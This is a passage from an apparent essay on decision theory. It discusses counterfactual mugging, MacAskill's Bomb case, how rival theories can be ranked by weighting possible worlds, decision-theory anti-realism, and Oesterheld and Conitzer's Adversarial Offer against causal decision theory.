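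This may suggest that the theory ignores evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus until he tasted both and found he prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that if we judge his choice by his earlier beliefs, he should order avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski, who defends updateless choice, replied in the comments that the best policy by the earlier beliefs is to order whichever sandwich he turns out to like. If he was 70% confident that he would prefer avocado, always ordering avocado had a 70% chance of getting him the better sandwich, while tasting both before choosing was certain to do so.

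In most decisions, an updateless agent acts as an ordinary agent would. If her payoff after each observation depends only on what she does after that observation, the best policy is to make the best choice in each case separately. The two agents can act differently when the payoff after one observation depends on what she would have done after another, as in Nesov's case, where what she receives after heads depends on what she would do after tails.

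Meacham acknowledges that his theory has counterintuitive results of its own. An alcoholic wants to enjoy the atmosphere of a bar but expects she would start drinking there. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going, even though she probably won't stay sober.

### Would you have bound yourself to pay?

The main argument for paying is that the agent would have agreed to it in advance. If someone had explained the deal to her before the toss and offered her a binding contract to pay after tails, both CDT and EDT would have recommended signing. Meacham's theory recommends the acts an agent would have bound herself to if she could. Supporters see no reason why she should need an actual contract to get the same benefits.

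A commenter on Nesov's post made the same point using the case where the coin lands heads. If Omega told you that it would have given you $10,000 but predicted that you would have refused to pay after tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays.

Updateless choice also has the advantage of consistency. Before the toss, followers of CDT and EDT would like to replace their theory with one that recommends paying. Demski argues that followers of FDT, by contrast, would endorse their own theory, and he thinks the best decision procedures, policies and acts should agree with one another.

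However, some arguments for choosing whole plans don't support counting ruled-out worlds. Meacham motivates his theory with a puzzle from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden and she will lose 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her slightly better off. If she decides piece by piece, she accepts them all and ends up with −9. A plan to stop after the first hundred would have given her almost the whole apple and let her stay. This is a good reason to evaluate plans, but every payoff in the puzzle is in Eve's own world.

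The same is true of a symmetrical version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. Agents who pay gain $9,900 every time and agents who refuse get nothing, so the difference is not due to luck. But the payers are richer in the actual world. An evidentialist who expects that she would have reasoned the same way after the other result will also pay, because her payment is evidence that she will receive the $10,000. The example is therefore an argument against CDT, but it doesn't settle whether payoffs in ruled-out worlds should count.

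In Nesov's original case, the argument from average payoff is circular. Paying averages $4,950 only if heads worlds are included, and the two sides disagree about whether to include them. Refusing is better by $100 if only tails worlds count. The argument that the agent would have bound herself to pay has a similar gap. Before the toss, signing a contract to pay would have given her an even chance of $10,000. That chance is gone once the coin lands tails, so her reason for signing is not by itself a reason to act as if she had signed.

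A critic can therefore accept everything supporters say about contracts and dispositions and still refuse to pay. MacAskill suggests applying expected utility separately to acts and characters, so he can say, much as Parfit does, that a good disposition can lead to a wrong act.

Meacham responds to the objection that an agent should act on her current credences instead of her initial ones. He says the objection presupposes the standard theory if it assumes that reasonable acts are those with the highest expected utility by current credences. He is right, but this gives neither side an advantage, since his own average presupposes that the agent should use her initial credences.

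### Bomb

In MacAskill's main counterexample, where the stakes are higher, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if and only if she expected the agent to take Right. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behavior again.

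CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right, while FDT recommends taking Left. An agent who would take Left even on seeing a bomb almost certainly never sees one and gets an empty box for free, whereas an agent who would take Right almost certainly has to pay $100. Before the prediction, then, the Left policy saves about $100 in return for a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. Its average payoff is higher unless the agent would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid that death. But once she sees the bomb, she knows the unlikely mistake has happened, and FDT still recommends Left.

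MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. FDT violates it in Bomb, and updateless agents violate it when they pay Omega. He adds that doing well in worlds the agent isn't in is not a compelling standard, and that CDT and EDT could meet it too if their defenders were allowed to choose the worlds.

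Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a similar result in a less gruesome case. A blackmailer has information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. Only if she predicts that the agent will pay does she start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends $1,000. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. People who would pay always receive the threat and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse receive it 0.09% of the time and lose $900 on average. So FDT recommends refusing, even to an agent who has received the threat and knows that refusing will cost $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

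Refusing to pay a blackmailer seems more sensible than taking the box with the bomb, although the arguments for the two choices have the same structure. This may be because real blackmailers come back for more and tell others who pays, so refusing has good effects that count even under CDT. In Bomb, the agent has no future predictors to influence, so the case is a better test of whether payoffs in ruled-out worlds matter in themselves.

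### How defenders of FDT respond

Demski denies that taking Left is bizarre. He compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains when it loses. The comparison helps explain why the Left policy was a good one, but the agent in front of the boxes can still save her life for $100, whereas a gambler can't take back a lost bet. A closer comparison would be a gambler deciding whether to honor a lost bet that nobody can enforce, and many people would think he needs a reason besides the odds to pay.

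Demski also argues that a decision problem is incomplete until it specifies how agents come to face it. If MacAskill had said only that Left kills the agent and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. But MacAskill also mentioned the predictor's failure rate, which introduced other ways things could have gone, and Demski insists on counting them. For CDT and EDT, the two descriptions are the same problem, because the agent has the same options with the same results. Demski's rule makes the updateless view consistent, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows what is in the boxes should care how she came to be there.

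*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues both that FDT is too vague to recommend anything and that its recommendations are extremely implausible. The vagueness charge is weaker in Bomb. Demski points out that we can draw the problem as an ordinary decision tree, with branches for the prediction and its possible error, and find the plan with the highest average payoff over the whole tree. CDT's advice corresponds to the stricter requirement that the plan also be best from each point the agent might reach.

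In another response, Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, noted that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If the predictor simulated an agent who sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves Left empty. In the rare case of a mistake, the real agent sees the bomb and pays $100 to take Right, as both updateless decision theory and common sense recommend.

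If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the real one can't be sure she isn't the simulation. Dai describes how a selfish person might reason: "If I am the simulation, I will vanish whatever I choose, and if I am real, Left will burn me, so I should take Right." Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking one of the people in them as "me". Dai thinks this is a limitation for humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way, but not for AI systems, which needn't be. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but had no answer to someone who says she made no such commitment and now prefers to live.

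We also have a reason to distrust our reaction to the story. Nobody could verify an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and one commenter thought it far more likely that the agent had been misled about the predictor. Suppose she would pay up to $10 million to avoid being burned. If she initially thought that someone with the Left policy had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a bomb, taking Right is the better policy even by FDT's calculation. Readers who can't fully believe the stated error rate may therefore be imagining a case in which FDT would also recommend Right.

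Among recent defenses, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must follow from the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps the recommendations but attributes them to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with your past self, rather than to decision theory.

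This reframing makes taking Left easier to understand, since people sometimes keep commitments even when doing so harms them greatly. But it also changes what a higher average can show. If the agent should pay Omega because she owes it to her past self, someone who recognizes no such debt isn't making a mistake about expected payoffs. The agent in Nesov's story also never made a commitment. She would be cooperating with a past self who would have agreed to the deal if she had heard of it.

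### Whose beliefs should the policy satisfy?

Someone who counts ruled-out worlds still has to decide how much of her evidence to set aside. In the mugging, Omega tells the agent about the deal and the result of the toss at the same time, so she never knows about the deal without knowing the result. To evaluate the deal from just before the toss, which is the obvious point to choose, she has to set aside how the coin landed and keep everything else she knows, and it isn't clear why she should set aside only the result.

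If she also forgets that she has met Omega, the answer may change. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent is sure to meet one of the two, and p is her initial credence that it will be No-mega. Paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should refuse if p is above about 0.33. She can't give Omega more weight because Omega is the one who turned up, since she has gone back to her initial credences.

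Going further back means relying on worse beliefs. Someone who has abandoned the religion of her childhood may not want to follow the policy she would have chosen as a child. Meacham considers using the agent's first credences but finds this arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have without any evidence, and also mentions those of an ideal person in her situation. Such credences may be too indefinite to settle even a simple Newcomb problem, as Greene's objection about the date of the prediction shows.

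The choice is harder still when the payoffs depend on a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100, and if it is even, Omega rewards people who would have paid had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd. An ideal reasoner would have known this from the start, so paying would never have looked profitable to her. An updateless theory can recommend paying only if it evaluates the policy as though the agent did not know the digit, and it must then specify which other mathematical facts she should pretend not to know.

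MacAskill shows that which theory a judge prefers can depend on what the judge knows. He asks which theory he would want his daughter to follow if a long-dead predictor had filled her boxes. He would hope she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the opaque box, but CDT if he had looked inside and she hadn't. Demski answers that we should use the probabilities that define the problem. This works for a thought experiment, whose author can stipulate a fair coin or a failure rate, but elsewhere an agent has to decide for herself which probabilities define her problem.

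## Which worlds belong in the average, and with what weights?

Counterfactual mugging specifies two worlds, one for each side of a fair coin, and each has a weight of one half. A general ranking of decision theories has no predefined set of worlds, so anyone who claims that one theory's followers do better across possible worlds has to choose the worlds and their weights. Different choices rank different theories first, and nobody has found a choice that is both neutral between the theories and definite enough to rank them.

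A world here is a complete course of events, including which decision problems people face and what each act pays. Let w₁ to wₙ be the chosen worlds, m(w) the weight of world w, and pay(T, w) the average payoff of theory T's followers in w. The weights add up to 1, and the theory's score is:

> Score(T) = m(w₁) × pay(T, w₁) + … + m(wₙ) × pay(T, wₙ)

### Mixing two problems

Suppose people only ever face two problems. One is Newcomb's problem, where EDT's followers average $799,000 more than CDT's. The other is Arntzenius's baseball bets, with every dollar replaced by a million. EDT's followers then lose $700,000 per game on average. CDT's followers gain $700,000, assuming they always bet on the Yankees, so they lead by $1,400,000. If f is the share of problems that are Newcomb's, EDT has the higher score when:

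> f × $799,000 > (1 − f) × $1,400,000

This is true if f is above about 64%.

| Share of Newcomb's problems | EDT's average | CDT's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$540,000 | $640,100 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $400,500 |
| 64% | $324,000 | $316,640 |
| 90% | $740,000 | $160,900 |

The stakes matter as much as the frequencies. With bets of a dollar or two, as in Arntzenius's original example, CDT leads by only $1.40 per game. EDT then scores higher if even one problem in 570,000 is Newcomb's. Neither theory implies how large the bets should be.

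An updateless agent takes one box and bets on the Yankees. She gets the better result in both problems, so she never falls behind, whatever f is. But adding a third problem could change this. In the case of Alice and Fred, for example, CDT's followers end up with $9 more than FDT's, and those sums could also be in millions.

Greene objects that EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't generalize, because its followers tend to end up poor in a world where people face transparent boxes. But whether a theory's success generalizes depends on which other problems we consider. For agents with limited time and ability, Greene would score theories by their weighted average success on a stipulated set of problems, so the ranking depends on that set.

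### Why equal weights produce a tie

Giving every world the same weight makes all decision rules equally good. A commenter in *How can we compare decision theories?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Omega asks whether you prefer red or blue, and pays you $1,000,000 if you name the color it likes. If Omegas who like red are as common as Omegas who like blue, neither answer is better.

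The same is true of any decision if we vary the payoffs but keep the agent's evidence the same. Suppose there are two acts, each of which pays either $1,000,000 or $1,000. There are four possible worlds: both acts pay the million, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. Each act pays the million in two of them, so it averages $500,500. Since the agent has the same evidence in all four worlds, a rule recommends the same act in each. Every rule therefore averages $500,500, including one that chooses the act that comes first alphabetically.

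The same argument applies with more acts or more possible payoffs. For any world in which one act has a higher payoff than another, there is a world in which their payoffs are swapped, so whatever a rule gains in the first world it loses in the second.

Learning from experience doesn't help either, because for every world in which an act keeps producing good results, there is another with the same history in which it stops. Mathematicians call such results "no free lunch" theorems. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, interpret them as showing that a method's future performance depends on the distribution of future problems, however well it did in the past.

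We might reasonably exclude the mirror images, because in many of them the agent is badly mistaken about the payoffs of her acts. Greene's procedure does this by requiring the imagined situation to match her beliefs. This prevents the tie, but it doesn't determine how common each problem should be, and problems that the agent understands perfectly can also come in opposing pairs.

The post that began the LessWrong discussion shows how to construct such a pair. The first scenario can be any in which two theories, A and B, recommend different acts. In the second, the agent may take one of two envelopes. Omega has simulated her in the first scenario, and it put $1,000,000 in the left envelope if she chose the act that B recommends there. The right envelope holds $1,000 either way.

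Suppose the first scenario is Newcomb's problem, B is CDT, and the simulation is right 90% of the time. Everyone should take the left envelope, and the averages are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Envelopes | Average if equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $900,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-boxers | $101,000 | $900,000 | $500,500 |

One-boxers have the higher average only if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the mixture. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem excludes the envelopes, but Greene's doesn't.

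One commenter replied that losing to such a trick doesn't reveal a flaw in a decision theory, because the agent didn't know how Omega would respond and could do no better than maximize expected utility. This is a good defense of an agent who loses once. But to take both scenarios into account, she still has to weight them by how likely she is to meet each one.

### Counting the problems people actually face

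The post suggests averaging over the problems people are likely to face in the real world. This would make the choice of decision theory partly an empirical question and stop fanciful cases from dominating the average.

Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about what this would imply for Newcomb's problem. One said anyone who seems to face it should suspect a hoax, and a theory that does badly there might still be best if it does better in more common situations. Another replied that people often face less extreme versions, because others predict what they would do and treat them accordingly. Neither had figures on how often this happens, and it is hard to see how to collect them without first deciding how accurate a prediction must be for a situation to count.

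Even with accurate figures for how often each problem occurs, the theory with the best average payoff might give bad advice about a rare problem. An agent who is confident that she faces Newcomb's problem wants to know what to do in it, and she can't learn that from how rare it is. Frequencies also change, so if CDT is rational because predictors are rare, it could become irrational when somebody builds more of them.

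The frequencies may even change in response to the theory people follow. A commenter illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An observer reports that over 100 games, an opponent played paper 35 times, rock 32 times and scissors 33 times. Against that record, always playing scissors would have won 35 games and lost 32, while rock and paper would each have lost more games than they won. So the player switches to scissors, which works until the opponent notices and starts playing rock.

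The same could happen to a decision theory. If many people start paying blackmailers, blackmail will become more common, so a theory's past score is a poor guide to how it would do if it became popular.

Using past success also requires judging which past cases are relevant. Clifton and the co-author compare judging people with picking stocks. Trusting your gut may work well for people and badly for stocks, plausibly because human intuition tracks character better than share prices. We should therefore trust a method's record only if we think whatever made it work before is still present. That belief needs support too, and if its only support is the record of our past beliefs, the same question arises.

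### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability have long faced a similar difficulty. Suppose we want to know the probability that a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live to eighty. The survival rates for fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners are all different, and she belongs to all three groups. Choosing the narrowest group she belongs to doesn't help, because a detailed enough description fits only her.

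Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of the same problem. Some accounts avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so by leaving it unclear why probability should guide our decisions.

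Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. The woman has one probability of reaching eighty given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons, and we don't need to ask which is her real probability. But he concedes that this doesn't settle which one we should rely on.

His distinction also applies to decision theories. "EDT does better than CDT" is incomplete until someone specifies the worlds and their weights. EDT does better if 90% of the problems are Newcomb's and CDT does better if 50% are, and these claims don't conflict. But anyone choosing a theory still has to decide which comparison to use.

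A theory's average payoff also depends on how we classify problems. Newcomb's problem belongs to the class in which somebody predicts the agent's choice, and to the wider class in which her choice is correlated with something it doesn't cause. The Smoking Lesion belongs only to the wider class, so EDT looks better if we score theories on the narrower one.

### Nearby worlds

If we count only the actual world, a theory may come out ahead by luck. Perhaps the only reliable predictor in history happened to favor two-boxers. We could reduce the role of luck by also counting worlds that are very similar to ours.

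Similarity to the actual world is hard to measure because worlds can differ from it in many respects. One world might differ from ours only in having a few machines that predict choices. Another might have no such machines, but people there reason more alike than they do here. Newcomb problems are more common in the first world, and more Prisoner's Dilemmas resemble Newcomb problems in the second. To decide which world is closer to ours, we would have to decide how much a machine matters relative to a difference in psychology, and the theories' scores might depend on our answer.

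Restricting the average to nearby worlds also leaves out many cases that philosophers use to distinguish the theories. If no nearby world contains a predictor with a million dollars to give away, the average provides no direct evidence about what to do when facing one. Greene thinks decision theory differs from medicine in this respect, because a pharmacist wants to treat a disease as it actually exists, while a decision theorist wants to know how to obtain what is valuable across possible worlds in general.

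### All possible worlds

Counting every possible world avoids having to draw a boundary, but there are infinitely many possible worlds, so equal weights can't add up to 1. If each world has the same positive weight, the total is more than 1, and if each has a weight of zero, the total is zero.

If there are infinitely many worlds, the share that contain each problem as we go down a list of them can depend on the order of the list. Suppose there are infinitely many Newcomb worlds and infinitely many baseball worlds, with the million-dollar stakes. If the list alternates between the two kinds, half the worlds are Newcomb worlds and CDT has the higher average. If it has two Newcomb worlds for every baseball world, two-thirds are Newcomb worlds and EDT has the higher average, about $367,000 to CDT's $301,000. Both lists can include every world exactly once and differ only in their order.

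Unequal weights can add up to 1. For example, the first world on the list could have a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Suppose the list alternates between Newcomb worlds and baseball worlds. If a Newcomb world comes first, the Newcomb worlds have a total weight of 2/3 and EDT leads. If a baseball world comes first, the Newcomb worlds have a total weight of 1/3 and CDT leads.

We could order the worlds from simplest to most complex, following Occam's razor, but how simple a world is depends on the language we use to describe it. Clifton and a co-author note that we can't defend Occam's razor by its past success without relying on it, because "it worked until today and will now stop" fits the past equally well. We would need some other argument for the principle before treating simpler worlds as more likely.

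A similar problem arises when worlds differ by degree. With a 90% reliable predictor, EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem whenever the small prize is less than 80% of the large one. Suppose the small prize can be anywhere from 10% to 100% of the large prize. If we spread the weight evenly over these percentages, the theories disagree in about 78% of the worlds. But we could also describe the same worlds by the ratio of the large prize to the small one, which ranges from 1 to 10. If we spread the weight evenly over that ratio, the theories disagree in about 97% of them.

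Very large payoffs can also leave a theory without a finite average. If the stakes double from one world to the next while the weights halve, every world counts equally in the score. The total for a theory that wins in every world then grows without limit, and a theory that wins in some worlds and loses in others may have no average at all.

### Can dominance replace the weights?

We wouldn't need weights if one theory did at least as well as its rivals in every world and better in some. The updateless agent has this advantage over followers of CDT and EDT in the mixture of Newcomb's problem and the baseball bets.

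However, no theory seems likely to do best in every world. The LessWrong post compares the situation to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which no strategy is best against every opponent. A strategy does worse than it could have if it begins by cooperating with an opponent who always defects, or by defecting against one who cooperates until she is betrayed and then never cooperates again.

*Splitting Decision Theories* claims that for any two distinct theories, there are thought experiments in which they recommend different acts. We can then imagine one Omega who rewards people for choosing the act the first theory recommends, and another who rewards them for choosing the act the second recommends. The paper also describes how such cases drive research. Someone proposes a theory, someone else finds a case in which its followers lose, and a new theory follows that handles the case.

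We could instead try to build a master theory that identifies the problem at hand and follows whichever theory does best in it. This would work for the mixture of Newcomb's problem and the baseball bets. It wouldn't work for Newcomb's problem and the envelopes, because the envelopes reward people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem raises the payoff there but lowers the payoff from the envelopes, so no policy does best in both. Dominance can rank the theories only if we first exclude problems like the envelopes, and then we would have to argue about which problems to exclude.

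### Using the agent's own prior

Another option is to weight the worlds by the agent's own prior, the credences she has before receiving any evidence. This avoids having to find a natural measure over all possible worlds. It also fits the view that what is rational for someone depends on what she believes.

However, it makes the ranking depend on who is judging. Suppose two people expect to face only Newcomb's problem and the million-dollar baseball bets. EDT scores higher than CDT for the one who is 80% confident that her next problem will be Newcomb's, but CDT scores higher for the other, who is only 50% confident, even though both are right about the payoffs. The commenter who described the Omegas with favorite colors was not fully satisfied with the advice to "just use priors" and wanted a theory that needs only a description of the problem at hand.

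The usual arguments for having a prior don't determine what it should be either. They typically show that people who violate certain rules can end up with a loss they could have avoided for certain. Clifton and a co-author point out that avoiding such losses only requires people to act *as if* they had some prior and some utilities. It doesn't require any particular prior, or even a precise one. Suppose an agent can only narrow her credence that she faces Newcomb's problem to between 50% and 80%. That range includes the 64% threshold, so her prior doesn't favor either theory. Clifton and the co-author would suspend judgment in such cases unless some other principle favors one of the theories.

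Even a precise prior doesn't settle whether the weights should depend on the theory we are scoring. In Greene's case, the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born. We could use the agent's credence in a full box given each theory, which favors one-boxing, or the same credence for both theories, which favors two-boxing. Choosing between these weightings is the original dispute between EDT and CDT.

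### Which agents become powerful?

We could instead ask which agents end up with the most power. One participant in an online discussion proposed this as a test of the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The participant suggested considering all worlds with a free market in which many intelligent AI agents make decisions in different ways, and adding up the probability of those where the most powerful agents satisfy the axiom. We could test decision theories in the same way.

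Counting worlds prevents a few enormous fortunes from dominating the result. This matters for the coin-toss bet that adds 50% to a player's wealth or removes 40%, which leaves only about 14% of players ahead after 100 tosses. But the test still needs a probability for each world, and it can reward recklessness.

If all agents bet on the same tosses, those who refuse to bet end up richer in about 86% of worlds. But suppose each agent has her own coin and a hundred of them stake everything. In almost every world, at least one of the hundred ends up richer than everyone who refused, so the most powerful agent is a gambler, even though most gamblers have lost almost all their money.

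Another participant expected the result to depend on how we measure power, because agents who maximize whatever we measure, such as expected resources, will do well.

### Is there a fact to find?

Gerdes, in the blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, argues that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best. On this view, the debate is more like an argument about the best programming language than one about the chemical structure of benzene. To compare theories, we have to imagine agents choosing differently from how they will in fact choose, and there are several ways to do so. Gerdes lists eight questions we might be asking, including these:

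- If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, which theory's advice would give her the better result? In Newcomb's problem the answer is CDT's, because the miracle could make the prediction false.
- Among actual agents, do those who more often choose as one theory recommends do better? Here Gerdes thinks EDT wins almost by definition.
- If the miracle happened earlier, when the agent acquired her programming, which theory would it be better for her to apply?
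- Which programmers produce more successful agents, those who make them prefer one option or those who make them prefer the other?

Some answers also depend on which problems the agents face, since a demon might punish people for adopting a theory, or agents for what their programmers believed. Gerdes thinks that once we specify the question and the problems precisely enough, nothing is left to debate.

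Gerdes also warns against trusting our intuitions about impossible choices. Gerdes's example is a "Floating Decision Theory" that tells someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but that is no reason to adopt the theory, because she can't float. Gerdes thinks Newcomb's problem has a similar defect, since we treat the choice as free while assuming it is predictable. A commenter replied that a decision theory only has to evaluate the options an agent has, and that floating would be good advice if the falling person had flying boots. The comparison is also weak for a predictor that is right only 90% of the time, because people then sometimes do what it didn't foresee.

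Another commenter compared decision theory to chemistry. Before modern chemistry, people might have thought there was no best way to classify materials, only different ways for cooks and metalworkers. Then chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful. The commenter argued that decision theory has also made progress, such as probability theory and game theory, so it may have more to discover. Someone later objected that the comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents, but many people who argue about decision theory seem to think there is an independent fact about what is rational.

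Gerdes claims only to have made a strong preliminary case. The list of questions shows that "better" is ambiguous, but not that every question on it matters equally to someone deciding what to do. A causalist facing the boxes can say that she wants the answer to the first question, and an evidentialist can say the same of the second. Denying that either of them is right may also cause problems. *Realism and Rationality* argues that rejecting facts about what people should do conflicts with some of the interests and research of the online community where many of these debates take place.

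Clifton and the co-author don't think we need such facts to reason about the question. People who doubt objective moral truths exist still reflect on which moral principles they find most convincing, and they can do the same with principles for weighting worlds. But they then have to defend the weights on grounds other than the success of the theory the weights favor.

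## Is there a measure of performance that does not presuppose a theory?

Everyone in this debate can agree on how many dollars each person takes home. They disagree about which of those amounts to compare, and each obvious comparison favors a theory that already endorses that comparison. An alternative is to judge a theory by its own standards, asking whether its followers incur losses they could foresee and avoid. The standard form of CDT fails such a test, but EDT fails a similar one, and too many other theories pass for the test to determine which is best.

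### A yardstick for every theory

Oesterheld argues in a blog post, *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, that there is no agreed way to tell which of two theories does better, even in a single, fully described problem. He suspects that finding one is "decision theory-complete". In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if, roughly, a solution to it would give you solutions to every other problem in the class. Oesterheld means that choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory, since it is fairly easy to work out which theory goes with which measure.

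We can test this by applying three measures to three problems. The first two are the original and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem. The third, which a commenter proposed in an online debate about EDT, is the original version with a miserly host. He offers the boxes to everyone who would take both, but to only one in 10,000 of those who would take only one. The agent in this problem has received the offer.

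| Measure | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, box full | Miserly host | Theory favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff given the act and the agent's evidence | One box, by $799,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 | One box, by $799,000 | EDT |
| Gain over the other act, with the boxes' contents held fixed | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 | CDT |
| Average payoff of the policy, judged ex ante | One box, by $799,000 | One box, by $799,100 | Both boxes, by $100,910 | Updateless theories |

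One-boxers who get the miserly host's offer average $900,000. If we also count the 9,999 in 10,000 one-boxers who never get it, their average falls to $90, compared with $101,000 for two-boxers.

Each measure matches a theory because it is the quantity that the theory's followers try to maximize, so citing it adds no support for the theory. People may find one of the measures attractive before they have a theory, but we can't tell which one from their verdict on a single problem. For example, Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to a class of undergraduates and found that few of the one-boxers followed EDT.

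One defender of FDT rejects Oesterheld's thesis and says that the utilities themselves are a clear measure. This defender thinks we could even show that EDT is wrong by running an experiment with 1,000 people, half of whose houses have termites. It is a domestic version of the stock-trading case from Soares and Fallenstein. A perfect predictor asks a homeowner for money if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay. Suppose that termites cost $1,000,000, that the letter asks for $1,000, and that half of each group would pay:

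| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| House has termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| House has no termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Average loss, everyone | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| Average loss, people who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Nobody needs to run the experiment to know these results. EDT's critics and evidentialists both cite correct averages, but the critics average over everyone, while the evidentialists average over people who get the letter.

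### The Adversarial Offer

A test would be harder to dismiss if it showed a theory's followers giving money away. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a game in which followers of CDT voluntarily lose money, even though they could have walked away with no loss. Newcomb's problem is not such a game, because two-boxers still gain at least $1,000. A demon who pays only the followers of a rival theory doesn't create one either, because he leaves other people relatively poor without making them hand over money.

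In their game, the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and cannot make her choice unpredictable to him by randomizing.

Whichever box she buys, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong about her, so she loses money on average:

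> 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing, while CDT recommends buying a box. The buyer can't influence yesterday's prediction, so CDT uses her credence that each box is full before she takes her own choice into account. The seller predicted that she would buy at most one box, so at least one is full. Her two credences must therefore add up to at least 1, which means that at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 more than buying nothing. Once she has paid, she and the seller both think the box is probably empty.

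This result is awkward for causalists because they do worse even by the measure that favors them in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can say that she has $1,000 more than if she had taken one box. But here, if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, buyers have $0.25 less on average than if they had declined.

In the three problems in the first table, two-boxing gains the same $1,000 in every state, so it doesn't matter how likely each state is. In the Adversarial Offer, buying a given box gains $2 in some states and loses $1 in others. Buying has a positive expected payoff if we weight the states by the buyer's credences before she chooses, but a negative one if we weight them by their actual frequencies among buyers.

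### Can a causalist avoid the loss?

The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, which matters because a causalist might deny that anyone could predict her well. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put in $2.10 instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT then values one of the boxes at $0.05 or more above its price, while buyers lose about $0.055 on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who knows its code can predict it perfectly.

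The buyer would do better to choose a box by tossing a coin if the seller couldn't foresee how it would land. She would find the $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking the box that looks better, and it permits the coin only when the two boxes look equally good. The seller can also empty both boxes if he sees her take out a coin. She would then lose money by tossing it, so CDT would recommend against it.

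Another response is to require that choices be ratifiable, meaning that no alternative looks better once the agent knows what she will choose. No option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If the buyer knows that she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she knows that she will decline, both boxes look worth buying. Schwarz has assumed that supporters of CDT should require ratifiability, and that when no act is ratifiable, the agent should be in a stable state of indecision, where no option is preferable to remaining undecided.

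In this game, she would be equally inclined to buy either box, so each would seem worth $0.50 more than it costs, and she would still buy one. If the seller can foresee which one, she loses $0.25 on average. Chloe's even split in the door game had the same flaw.

A more promising proposal is to let the buyer have no definite opinion about which box is full. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. On one distribution the first box is probably empty, and on another the second box is, so she declines both. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more in every state. The Adversarial Offer therefore counts against standard CDT, but someone can accept this objection and remain a two-boxer.

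### Paying to avoid your own choice

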